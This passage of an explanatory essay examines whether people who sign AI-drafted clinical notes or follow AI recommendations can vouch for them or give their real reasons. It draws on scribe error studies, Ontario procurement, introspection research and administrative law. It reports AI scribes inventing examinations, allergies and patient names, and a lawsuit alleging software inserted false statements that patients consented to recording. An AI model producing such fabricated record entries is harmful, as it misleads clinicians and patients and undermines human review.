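| On the telephone, the clinician remarked that they couldn't examine the patient | A physical examination, with a description of the rash | What act did they perform? |
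| The patient still had to arrange a heart tracing with reception | A heart tracing done in the clinic that day | What act did they perform? |
| The clinician asked whether an earlier doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin | Advice about aspirin, given at this visit | Who acted? |
| The clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis | The advice that followed, without any diagnosis | For what reasons did they act? |

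The invented examinations came from two of the three products, across 10 consultations. The missing diagnoses all came from the third product and seem to reflect the format of its notes. Without the diagnosis, a reader can see what the clinician recommended but not why, even though the clinician had explained the reason aloud.

Some of the other errors could be dangerous. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note listed a definite allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. The scribes also filled in missing identities. When one patient's name was inaudible, the note called them "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

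Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that scribes need evaluation. No live patients took part, and the scribes had no access to a patient record, which in many clinics would have supplied the name, sex and date. Leaving out invented identities and dates reduces the share of notes with an error to 24.8%. A physician among the researchers upheld 20 of 21 randomly chosen findings, and a clinician from outside the team upheld 12 of 12. But the two also endorsed all 13 possible errors that the models had rejected, which were mixed in with the findings. Either the models had rejected real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error.

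### What counts as a reviewed note?

The count also depended heavily on the standard of review. Fox and colleagues had one model judge 1,295 of the candidate errors, from 115 notes, twice with the same notes and transcripts. The strict instruction was to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to, and the model accepted 9.3%. The lenient instruction was to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even something minor or arguable, and the model accepted 79.0%. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% under the strict instruction to 96.5% under the lenient one.

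Clinicians presumably differ in the same way. One may sign a note after checking that nothing in it is dangerous, while another corrects every misplaced sentence. Both could honestly call this a review, so a reader can't tell from a signature attesting review which standard the clinician applied. The same is true of signatures that attest review under the FDA's rule on electronic signatures.

Fox and colleagues also did not test how many of the errors a signing clinician would have caught. They cite a preprint by Bergman and colleagues, who work for a scribe vendor, in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. Some of that difference may again come from different standards for what counts as an error.

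In Ontario, doctors don't have to confirm that they reviewed a scribe's note at all. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how the province chose scribes for its doctors. Supply Ontario, the government's purchasing agency, had given every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with what they had heard. All 20 of the products that won approval had made mistakes:

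- 9 invented information, such as a finding of "no masses" that nobody had mentioned.
- 12 named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

Two recordings are too few to estimate how often each product makes mistakes. The vendors also produced their notes unobserved, so they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result. Accuracy counted for 4% of a bidder's score, compared with 30% for the bidder's presence in Ontario. Accuracy had no minimum mark, so a product could have scored zero on it and still won approval.

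OntarioMD, which helps the province's doctors use digital tools, had issued guidelines telling them to review the notes. The Auditor General, Shelley Spence, recommended that the software make users confirm their review. Supply Ontario accepted the recommendation, but promised only to work with vendors to determine whether this would be feasible in future purchases.

A bare signature does not show whether a clinician reviewed a note or just let it through. With a mandatory confirmation, the clinician would explicitly claim to have reviewed it, but this would still take only one click, and the click would appear on every note, including those nobody had read. The confirmation might be most useful later, if something went wrong, because a clinician who had confirmed a review would have to describe it when questioned, as Stephan had to describe how he signed his affidavits.

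Regulators in Great Britain also depend on the clinician's review. Fox and colleagues explain that, under guidance the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published in July 2026, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. Such a scribe is exempt from the checks that devices face because a clinician is expected to read what it writes. NHS England does require organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate and keep auditing their own notes. But if a change of instruction can move the count from 9.3% to 79.0%, a supplier's error rate means little without an account of how it was measured.

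### Patients who read their own notes

Patients are also present at the consultation, and some have found errors that their clinicians missed. Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, draws on a survey of 4,039 adults and 44 voluntarily submitted accounts in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). One contributor, a healthcare professional, noticed a wrong diagnosis. The clinic eventually corrected it and told her it was "a typo". If a scribe had invented the diagnosis, the clinic's explanation of the error was also wrong.

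The Next Web reports similar cases that Healthwatch England collected. One note wrongly recorded a doctor telling a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. These cases show that errors get past clinicians, but 44 self-selected stories can't show how often. Patients are also an unreliable check. Nearly 90% of the people surveyed with an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used, either because there wasn't one or because nobody mentioned it. Patients who don't know about the scribe have less reason to read the note closely. Of all respondents, 69% said they would feel more comfortable if the clinician clearly committed to checking the note.

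A California lawsuit concerns a statement about the consultation that the clinician could have checked from memory. Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, in late November 2025 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*). *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports that Saucedo alleges a clinic recorded his July appointment with an AI scribe called Abridge without telling him. He says he found out when he read his notes. He also claims that the software automatically inserted statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented". His lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. Sharp said it could not comment on pending litigation, and the allegations have not been proven in court.

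If Saucedo is right, a clinician signed a note containing a false statement about what that clinician had done. If software adds the same sentence about consent to every note, the sentence is not evidence that a patient consented, even when the doctor did ask. The recording might not show whether the patient consented either, because a clinician should ask before starting it.

### How long should the recording last?

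When Saucedo complained, the clinic allegedly told him that the recording could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month before deletion. A patient who reads the note the week of the visit could ask someone to compare it with the recording, but by the next annual check-up the recording would be gone. The EU AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but that rule does not require anyone to keep a recording of a patient's voice.

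The rules on making the recording differ more clearly. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it. In England, NHS staff don't currently need patients to opt in, because the scribe supports patients' direct care. Under NHS guidance, though, clinicians should tell patients about the scribe at the start. Healthwatch England recommends that providers tell patients whom to contact about errors and how long they will keep the data, which would at least show patients how long they have to dispute the note.

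Keeping every recording for years would make notes easier to check, but it would create a large store of intimate conversations. The Auditor General of Ontario describes a breach at a hospital in September 2024, when an unapproved transcription tool recorded patient information at a meeting and automatically sent its notes to current and former staff. Patients might also withhold important information, which would leave the recordings incomplete. In Healthwatch England's survey, 48% were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 28% when talking about mental health and 23% when talking about domestic abuse.

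A transcript takes up less space than audio, is quicker to search, and would be enough to expose the abandoned splint. But it wouldn't reveal words that the software had transcribed incorrectly. Rebecca Andrews, a physician quoted in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, points out that "do" and "don't" sound alike. If the transcript has the wrong one, the note will match it, and only the audio could show the mistake. A clinic could also keep just the passages that support particular statements in the note.

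### Would the clinician have written a better note?

Clinicians forget things, mishear patients and copy old text, so an error rate for AI scribes is hard to interpret without one for clinicians. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) summarises the largest comparison so far, by researchers at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American veterans. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardised primary care visits. Thirty raters, who didn't know which notes came from scribes, scored them for qualities such as accuracy and thoroughness. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was especially large for a patient with back pain, where clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the scribes 20.3, according to The Hospitalist.

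Some of the recordings were deliberately difficult. NEJM Clinician notes that two included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another both speakers wore masks. The clinicians worked from the same recordings, but because they were in a study, they probably wrote more carefully than they would at the end of a long clinic. The scoring method may also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two sets of ratings of the same emergency department notes, made with an earlier version of the scale, had a correlation of only 0.07.

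Smaller comparisons are more favourable to scribes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation at an outpatient service, 18 AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes for the same appointments averaged 34.6. The AI notes scored higher on thoroughness and organisation, and the clinicians' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy. This combination could mislead a later reader, who may take thoroughness and organisation as signs of care.

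*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) found invented content in 31% of an AI scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits, according to Fox and colleagues. All the study's researchers disclosed ties to the scribe's vendor. The physicians' rate seems high and may partly reflect a strict rating method. Still, a physician's signature never guaranteed that a note the physician wrote was right. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians do.

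AI scribes mainly save time. *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (Hassey and Gooch, 2026) reports results from NHS England's evaluation of more than 17,000 patient encounters. Appointments were 8.2% shorter, clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, and each consultation took two to three minutes less. Hassey and Gooch are sceptical of scribes but don't dispute these figures. They worry that clinicians do some of their thinking while writing the note, so a clinician who only signs it may have thought less about the case. Scribes can also improve the record. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, clinicians were more likely to be able to include as much detail as they wanted when they used a scribe.

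Evidence on workload is more mixed. Taylor and colleagues say earlier research showed that AI scribes reduced the time spent per note and might reduce burnout. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the 'modest savings' chapter* reports that scribes did not significantly reduce the time clinicians spent on records after hours, perhaps because clinicians were still checking and editing drafts. Andrews told TechTarget that the time saved on writing now goes into review.

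The saving of two to three minutes already excludes any time clinicians spent checking the notes, so it doesn't show how much checking they did. Reading a 500-word note at 250 words a minute takes two minutes. If the clinicians were already reading every note in full, the saving is real and their signatures attest a good deal. But careful reading would use up much of the time the scribe saved if most of them were only skimming.

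## Can someone who followed AI advice give their real reasons?

A clinician who signs an AI-drafted note without reading it can usually still explain the treatment, because she chose it herself during the consultation. Someone who adopts an AI system's decision may find it harder to explain. Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a loan, and the loan officer refuses it. If the applicant asks why, the officer could give a reason that is true, and even convincing, but is not why she refused.

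"Why did you do it?" can ask for three different things:

- the *motivating reason*, which is the consideration that moved the person to act;
- the *justifying reason*, which counts in favour of the act whether or not the person thought of it;
- the *stated reason*, which the person gives when somebody asks.

The same fact often explains why a person made a decision, justifies the decision, and appears in the record as the reason for it. For example, a clerk refunds £40 because the kettle was broken, which justifies the refund, and writes "broken kettle" on the form. But the philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, yet not do it for that reason.

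With the loan, all three can differ. A self-employed decorator applies for £15,000 and the model recommends refusal. The officer has never known the model to be badly wrong, and she has 30 more applications to deal with, so she refuses. She then needs a reason to put in the letter, so she looks through the file, sees that he opened his account only ten months ago, and cites his short banking history. His statements, which she hasn't opened, show that his two largest customers have stopped paying him.

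| Kind of reason | In this case | What an outsider could find |
|---|---|---|
| Motivating | The model recommended refusal and she trusted it | The recommendation, if the bank logged it, but not how much she relied on it |
| Justifying | He has lost most of his income | The bank statements, with nothing to connect them to the decision |
| Stated | His banking history is short | The letter |

The refusal was sound, and everything in the letter is true. But if the decorator believes the letter, he will wait until his account is older and apply again, although he still can't afford the repayments. An auditor who reads a thousand such letters will conclude that the bank gives great weight to account age.

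By the time the officer has written the letter, she may sincerely believe that the short banking history was the reason for the decision.

### Stockings, cords and detergent

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one study, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings, said which pair was the best quality, and explained why. The pairs were identical. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewers asked whether position could have made a difference, almost everyone said no.

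Some of the other experiments they describe are closer to AI advice, because something prompted people towards an answer. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they usually solved it within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, explained his solution by saying he had imagined monkeys swinging from trees.

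Maier also gave some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, before the useful hint of the moving cord. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and that the moving cord had played no part.

Nisbett and Wilson produced a similar effect with words. Students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. The pairs raised the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

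Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons work out what would plausibly cause such a decision, much as an observer would, instead of remembering how they decided. Their answers will therefore be right when the real influence was both noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

By this theory, the loan officer should be able to say that she followed a recommendation on her screen, because it is easy to notice and an obvious reason for refusing a loan. She is less likely to know whether the model's wording swayed her, or the order in which it listed the decorator's problems. Even if she knows that she followed the model, she may not say so in a letter.

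The studies don't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson said they had mostly chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, but also that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study confuses the causes of a mental process with the process itself. On that view, a shopper might be aware of comparing the stockings without knowing what determined the result. This would defend introspection, but it wouldn't help an applicant or an auditor much, because they mainly want to know what determined the decision.

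### Explaining a choice you didn't make

Nisbett and Wilson could show only that a group's explanations left out something that had influenced the group, because any one shopper might really have preferred the stockings she picked. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to test individual explanations.

In one experiment, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. Three times in each session, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

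Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The total was no more than 26% even when it included everyone who said in a later interview that they had noticed something. People who could look for as long as they liked noticed more often, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

Most participants went on to explain a choice they had not made. Some cited details found only in the photograph they had rejected, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others seem to have remembered their real reason, and praised the woman's smile even though the woman in the swapped photograph wasn't smiling. Independent raters found the explanations after a swap just as confident, detailed and emotional as the genuine ones. Johansson and colleagues called the effect *choice blindness*.

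The engineer who merged the retry code could be in a similar position when her colleague asks about the queue, since she never weighed it against a timer. If people can explain why they chose a face they had actually rejected a few seconds earlier, she may well give a fluent reason for the queue after eight months. Her colleague couldn't tell from her tone that she had just thought of it.

The main criticism of the experiment is that people may notice a swap and not mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews with the participants had ruled this out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They ran a computer version with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen when someone is surprised. The pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the person reported the swap, and some participants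 admitted afterwards that they had noticed swaps without saying so. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people notice the mismatch but are reluctant to report it. However, a wider pupil doesn't prove that someone consciously noticed the swap, and few participants had swapped trials that they never reported at all.

Later studies also found that people detected more swaps than in the original experiment:

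- In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10% of adolescents noticed at the time, but more than half said afterwards that they had.
- In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 40.5% of 264 manipulations.
- In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, they detected 60.9% of 238, mostly in retrospect.

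Retrospective answers may be too high, since it is easy to believe that you had suspected a trick once somebody asks about one.

If Grassi and colleagues are right, people know themselves better than Johansson and colleagues thought, but their explanations are no more reliable as records. A participant who notices the swap and praises the wrong face anyway states a reason she knows is not her motivating reason. She apparently does so just to avoid an awkward moment, and a loan officer facing an auditor has more to lose and so more reason to do the same.

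### When people do know their reasons

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. Its five studies had 1,144 participants, some of whom made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices and compared them with the reports.

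The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, gives 0.40 to 0.70 as the typical range in earlier research. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them barely lowered the correlations. Other participants saw all of someone's choices and could earn money by working out the weights, but they were less accurate than the person who had made the choices. So the choosers apparently knew something about their own decisions that they couldn't have inferred just from seeing their own choices.

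These participants worked under conditions that the loan officer may not have. They compared the attributes themselves, with all nine in front of them, and reported straight afterwards. They also described a pattern over 100 choices, so someone could get the pattern right and still misremember why she turned down a particular flat. If the officer weighs each applicant's income, debts and history herself before looking at the recommendation, the study suggests she could describe her policy quite accurately. If she starts from the recommendation, she may have no weights of her own to report.

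### "It has been right in 95 of 100 such cases"

The officer could also write truthfully that she refused the loan because the model recommended it, and that the model has been right in 95 of 100 such cases. This moved her to act, it counts in favour of refusing, and she has stated it, so the three kinds of reason coincide again. She would also meet the definition of answerability, since she has given the reason she acted on.

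Some philosophers would call that a good reason. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that it normally makes sense to accept someone else's authority if you would act better on the reasons that already apply to you by following their directives than by judging those reasons yourself. The directive then replaces your own assessment rather than being one more factor to weigh. If the model has already taken the decorator's income into account, an officer who marks him down again for low income counts it twice.

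Raz's point about reliability also applies to a model's recommendations, which bind nobody, although he was writing mainly about authorities whose directives are binding, such as governments and arbitrators. For example, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 240 people judged whether the asking prices in 16 used-car adverts were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected the advice in 30.5% of their decisions, and about two-thirds of those rejections were mistakes. The groups averaged between 61.8% and 66.9% correct, depending on what the system showed them, while anyone who always followed the advice could have expected 75%. The participants had some experience of buying or judging used cars but were not dealers, and an expert might have done better.

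Philosophers of testimony study when people may believe something because somebody told them. David Hume held that people are justified in trusting witnesses because experience shows that witnesses are usually right. A track record is this kind of evidence. C. A. J. Coady objected in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody has personally checked more than a tiny part of what they believe on other people's word. The loan officer almost certainly didn't count the 100 cases herself. Somebody at the bank or the vendor told her the figure, so her reason depends on their testimony as well as on the model.

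With loans, the figure is also hard to establish, because the bank never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. "Right in 95 of 100 such cases" may describe loans the bank approved, which is not the kind of case the officer is deciding. To check her reason, an outsider would need to know who counted, which cases they included, and what they meant by "right".

Even if the figure is sound, it is the same for every applicant. If the officer put the same sentence in 100 rejection letters, about five would go to people she should have accepted, and nothing in those five would distinguish them from the rest. Raz illustrated a related problem with the example of adding up some 30 numbers. A tiny mistake can be obvious, for example if the total is a whole number when exactly one of the figures has a decimal, while a mistake of several thousand can be impossible to find without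 redoing the sum. Similarly, an officer who defers to the model can still catch obvious mistakes, such as treating an applicant as 212 years old, but may miss serious ones.

Walton accepts that a good track record makes deference rational, but worries that the better a system performs, the less anyone feels a need to check it, including when it is wrong. Walton compares this to the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger space shuttle. A component kept performing outside its tested limits and returning intact, and each safe return made the next launch look more acceptable. If a bank's officers similarly stop checking a model, "the model is usually right" will still be their honest reason, but the bank will collect less and less evidence that it is true.

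### Getting the answer without the explanation

Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that deferring to someone can give you the right answer but not an understanding of why it is right, which also matters. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she imagines Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor asks a normally reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but Eleanor doesn't understand why.

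Hills treats understanding why something is so as a set of abilities. Someone who understands can follow another person's explanation and give it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, give the reasons for the conclusion, and do the same for a similar case. Eleanor can do none of this from what her friend told her, so if someone asks her about eating eggs, she has to go back to the friend.

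The last ability matters most to an outsider with questions. Suppose the decorator asks whether he would have got £8,000, or whether one new customer would have changed the decision. An officer who understood the refusal could tell him. An officer who deferred to the model would have to run it again with different figures, which would give her only those two answers. If she kept going, she might start to see what mattered, but she would be learning this only after she had signed.

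Hills was writing about morality, and not everyone accepts her view even there. Paulina Sliwa argued in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that there is nothing wrong with relying on moral advice and that people often have good reason to distrust their own judgment. Whether the decorator will repay £15,000 is mostly a factual question, so deferring on it should be less troubling than Eleanor's deference. But whether a bank should refuse people because of where they live is a moral question. If the model does this, the officer who follows its advice takes a position on that question and may never find out that she has done so.

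So which decisions need somebody who understands? A warehouse manager who delays a delivery because the forecast predicts a storm doesn't need to understand meteorology. The forecast faces a test every day, storms are much alike for her purposes, and nobody is owed an explanation of the weather. Deference is a weaker basis for a decision when:

- the person affected is entitled to an explanation of their own case, and not only of how the adviser usually performs;
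- someone will have to apply the decision to new cases, or repair what came out of it;
- the case may be unlike those in the track record;
- people disagree about what counts as a right answer, as they might about Walton's "high performers".

The retry code falls under the second of these. The engineer's real reason for merging it was probably that the tests passed, but knowing this doesn't help her colleague repair the code.

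### Can the AI supply the missing reasons?

Having the model explain its reasoning could help if the officer checked the explanation against what she knows before deciding whether to accept it. Any reasons she accepted would then become hers. Two recent experiments suggest that people don't read explanations in quite this way.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people play hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for "personality fit", and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. Personality fit counted for more than either education or experience in the formula that determined the right answer, and participants earned a small sum for each correct decision. For each candidate,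 they recorded their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw brief or extensive reasoning.

| What participants saw | Agreement with the AI when they had the extra rating | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief reasoning | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
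| Extensive reasoning | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

The reasoning led people to agree more often with an AI that lacked the most important fact, so they benefited less from knowing that fact themselves. The effect was modest, since even the last group kept most of the benefit. But it occurred in favourable conditions, because participants knew exactly what the AI was missing and had already committed to a view. A loan officer who has met the decorator and knows he is about to sign a large contract may not realise that the model lacks this information.

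Mishra and colleagues tested whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad. In the used-car experiment, half the participants saw a short explanation with the advice.

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode the advice when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The first difference was statistically significant and the second was not. Explanations improved people's decisions overall, but the AI was right three times out of four, so anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their decisions. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that explanations helped people recognise the advice they should have rejected.

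More detail could make this worse. Some participants also saw the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed. Participants who saw the verdicts overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% for those who did not. They seem to have taken agreement between the verdicts as confirmation, but seeing them disagree did not change their decisions.

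Neither experiment had people explain their individual decisions, so neither shows directly whether they could have given their real reasons. But both show how the file could become misleading. If the bank stores the model's explanation next to the officer's refusal, a reader will naturally take it as her reasoning. She may instead have been persuaded merely because there was an explanation, or she may have accepted the recommendation even though she thought the explanation was poor.

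People treat an adviser's reasons and its recommendation separately. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a choice of AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with their children. In 40% of cases, participants preferred the adviser that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. If people can like the reasons and reject the decision, they can presumably also accept the decision and reject the reasons, and a log of accepted recommendations wouldn't show this. A persuasive explanation may also not match how the model reached its answer, as Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

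### "The one who decides must hear"

Long before AI, American courts dealt with officials who signed other people's conclusions. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, set the maximum fees that livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. The agents sued, claiming that he had neither heard nor read the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that if this was true, they had not had the hearing the law required. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". Subordinates could collect and analyse the evidence, but the person deciding had to consider it.

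Wallace then testified that he had read parts of the bulky record from time to time to get its general sense, read the agents' written arguments at home, and discussed the proposed findings with officials. He said the order represented "my own independent reactions" to the findings of his department's Bureau of Animal Industry. Many people who work with AI advice could truthfully describe their decisions as their own independent reactions to a model's findings.

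The Supreme Court set the order aside in 1938 because the agents had had no fair chance to answer the department's case against them, not because Wallace had read too little. When the dispute came back in 1941, the Court said that he should never have had to answer such questions. Justice Frankfurter compared him to a judge, who can't be cross-examined about how he reached a verdict. Courts have since allowed exceptions, chiefly where there is strong evidence of bad faith. The decider must still consider the evidence, but outsiders usually can't question the decider to find out whether that happened. One argument for having a person carry out decisions is that people can be questioned afterwards, but senior American officials often can't be.

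Courts rely instead on the reasons an agency gives when it acts. In the leading case, *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the managers of a utility holding company had bought its shares while it was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them exchange those shares for shares in the new company on the same terms as other investors, citing principles it believed courts had already established. The Supreme Court found that those principles didn't forbid the purchases. The SEC's lawyers offered other grounds, but the Court refused to consider whether these were sufficient, because the SEC had not relied on them when it acted.

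Under *Chenery*, a reason that would justify a decision is not enough if the agency did not give it. The rule applies to government agencies, not to banks, but if it applied to the loan, a court could not uphold the refusal because of the decorator's lost customers when the letter cited only the age of his account. Congress gave the SEC the job of exercising judgment, and a court that upheld the order on some better ground would be exercising that judgment itself. Also, a good lawyer can nearly always find some justification for a decision after it has been made.

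The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result for reasons drawn from its own experience of such reorganisations, and the Supreme Court upheld its order in 1947. The managers were no better off, but later managers could study the SEC's new reasons, apply them to their own plans and dispute them in court.

*Chenery* requires an agency to have given its reasons at the time, but doesn't usually require anyone to prove that they were the real ones. A rare exception was *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), which concerned the government's plan to ask about citizenship in the national census. The Commerce Secretary said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights law. Emails and other documents showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court concluded that the stated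 reason was contrived and sent the decision back.

An official who followed a model's recommendation and signed the reasons it had drafted would probably satisfy *Chenery*. The order would include reasons given at the time of the decision, and a court could judge whether they supported the result. But the court would need something like the emails in the census case to discover that those reasons were not why the official made the decision. Such emails might not exist if the official had just read the draft and clicked "approve".

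## Does closer collaboration with the AI make a decision easier or harder to trace?

An official who clicks "approve" on a model's draft leaves a record of one choice. If she had worked out the decision with the model, she might have made dozens of choices, and an outsider with the transcript could read them all. That should make the decision easier to explain, but it might be harder to tell which parts of the result came from her and which from the model.

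Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that closer collaboration makes a decision both easier and harder to trace, and that this trade-off is "unavoidable". They focus mainly on legal responsibility, but their argument depends on whether anyone can find out whose input produced the result.

### The person as an oracle

Their model comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. An *oracle machine* is an idealised computer that follows fixed rules but can pause and write down a question for an outside source, the oracle, to answer. The rules don't specify how the oracle finds its answers.

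Chiodo and colleagues treat the software as the machine and the person as the oracle. The developer can't predict the person's answers and has to design software that can use whatever she says. She needn't be wise, and she may be tired, make mistakes, or answer the same question differently later.

The machine's possible actions form a tree that branches wherever different answers would change what it does next. A question is a *real query* if its branches don't all lead to the same set of possible results. A route planner's question about whether the driver wants a dark screen isn't a real query about the route, because her answer doesn't affect it. The person can also stop the machine, but stopping doesn't count as a result. The paper distinguishes three arrangements by their number of real queries and illustrates them with a route planner.

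| Arrangement | The person's real choices | Route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None, but she can stop the process | The driver enters a start and a destination, gets one route, and takes it or ignores it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The planner offers several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and she picks one |
| Involved interaction | More than one, often with no limit set in advance | She says she wants to visit her sibling, and the planner asks when, with whom and with what luggage. It may end up suggesting the train |

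By these definitions, the engineer who merged the 4,000 lines was only a trivial monitor, because the model gave her one replacement for the retry code to accept or reject. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a mandatory sign-off a "gate" and would count her as a necessary part of the process, however routine her approval was. Both descriptions fit, since the code could not have gone live without her approval, but that approval did not change any line of it.

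People can also have a real choice and not use it. Chiodo and colleagues think this happened to the lenders in the SCHUFA case, who could have weighed the credit score against other evidence but mostly just applied it.

### Twenty questions or a million routes

Suppose a route planner needs 20 yes-or-no answers from a driver, such as whether to avoid tolls. Each question doubles the number of possible combinations, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. In principle, the planner could work out a route for every combination and let the driver choose from the list. Reading the list at one route a second would take her about 12 days without a break, while answering the 20 questions would take a few minutes.

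If the 20 questions are fixed in advance, the two methods are mathematically almost the same, because a fixed set of questions amounts to one very large question. The visit to the sibling is different because each answer can determine what the planner asks next.

The route is easier to trace when the list of questions is fixed. An outsider who has the driver's answers can change one, keep the other 19, and run the planner again. If the route changes, that answer made a difference. Twenty reruns would test every answer individually. But if the questions depend on earlier answers, changing the third answer may replace the fourth question with a different one, and the log won't contain the driver's answer to that.

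### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Under trivial monitoring, an outsider sees only the system's input and output. Each real query to the person also reveals part of what happens in between. For example, if a credit-scoring system asks a lender whether an applicant's postcode is relevant, anyone who reads the log learns that the system might use postcodes. Chiodo and colleagues compare involved interaction to a chain of small black boxes with readable exchanges between them.

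One argument is that a longer exchange between a person and an AI makes it harder to identify the decision that mattered most. Each answer the person gives changes what the AI does next, and each question the AI asks changes how the person sees the problem. When the person gives only a single approval, it is clear that they decided to use the system and then accepted its output.

This tendency is plausible, but they have not proved that it is "unavoidable." Their mathematics defines the three arrangements but doesn't measure explanation or attribution. They are also more cautious when they discuss logs, saying only that the effect of a person's input *may* be impossible to evaluate.

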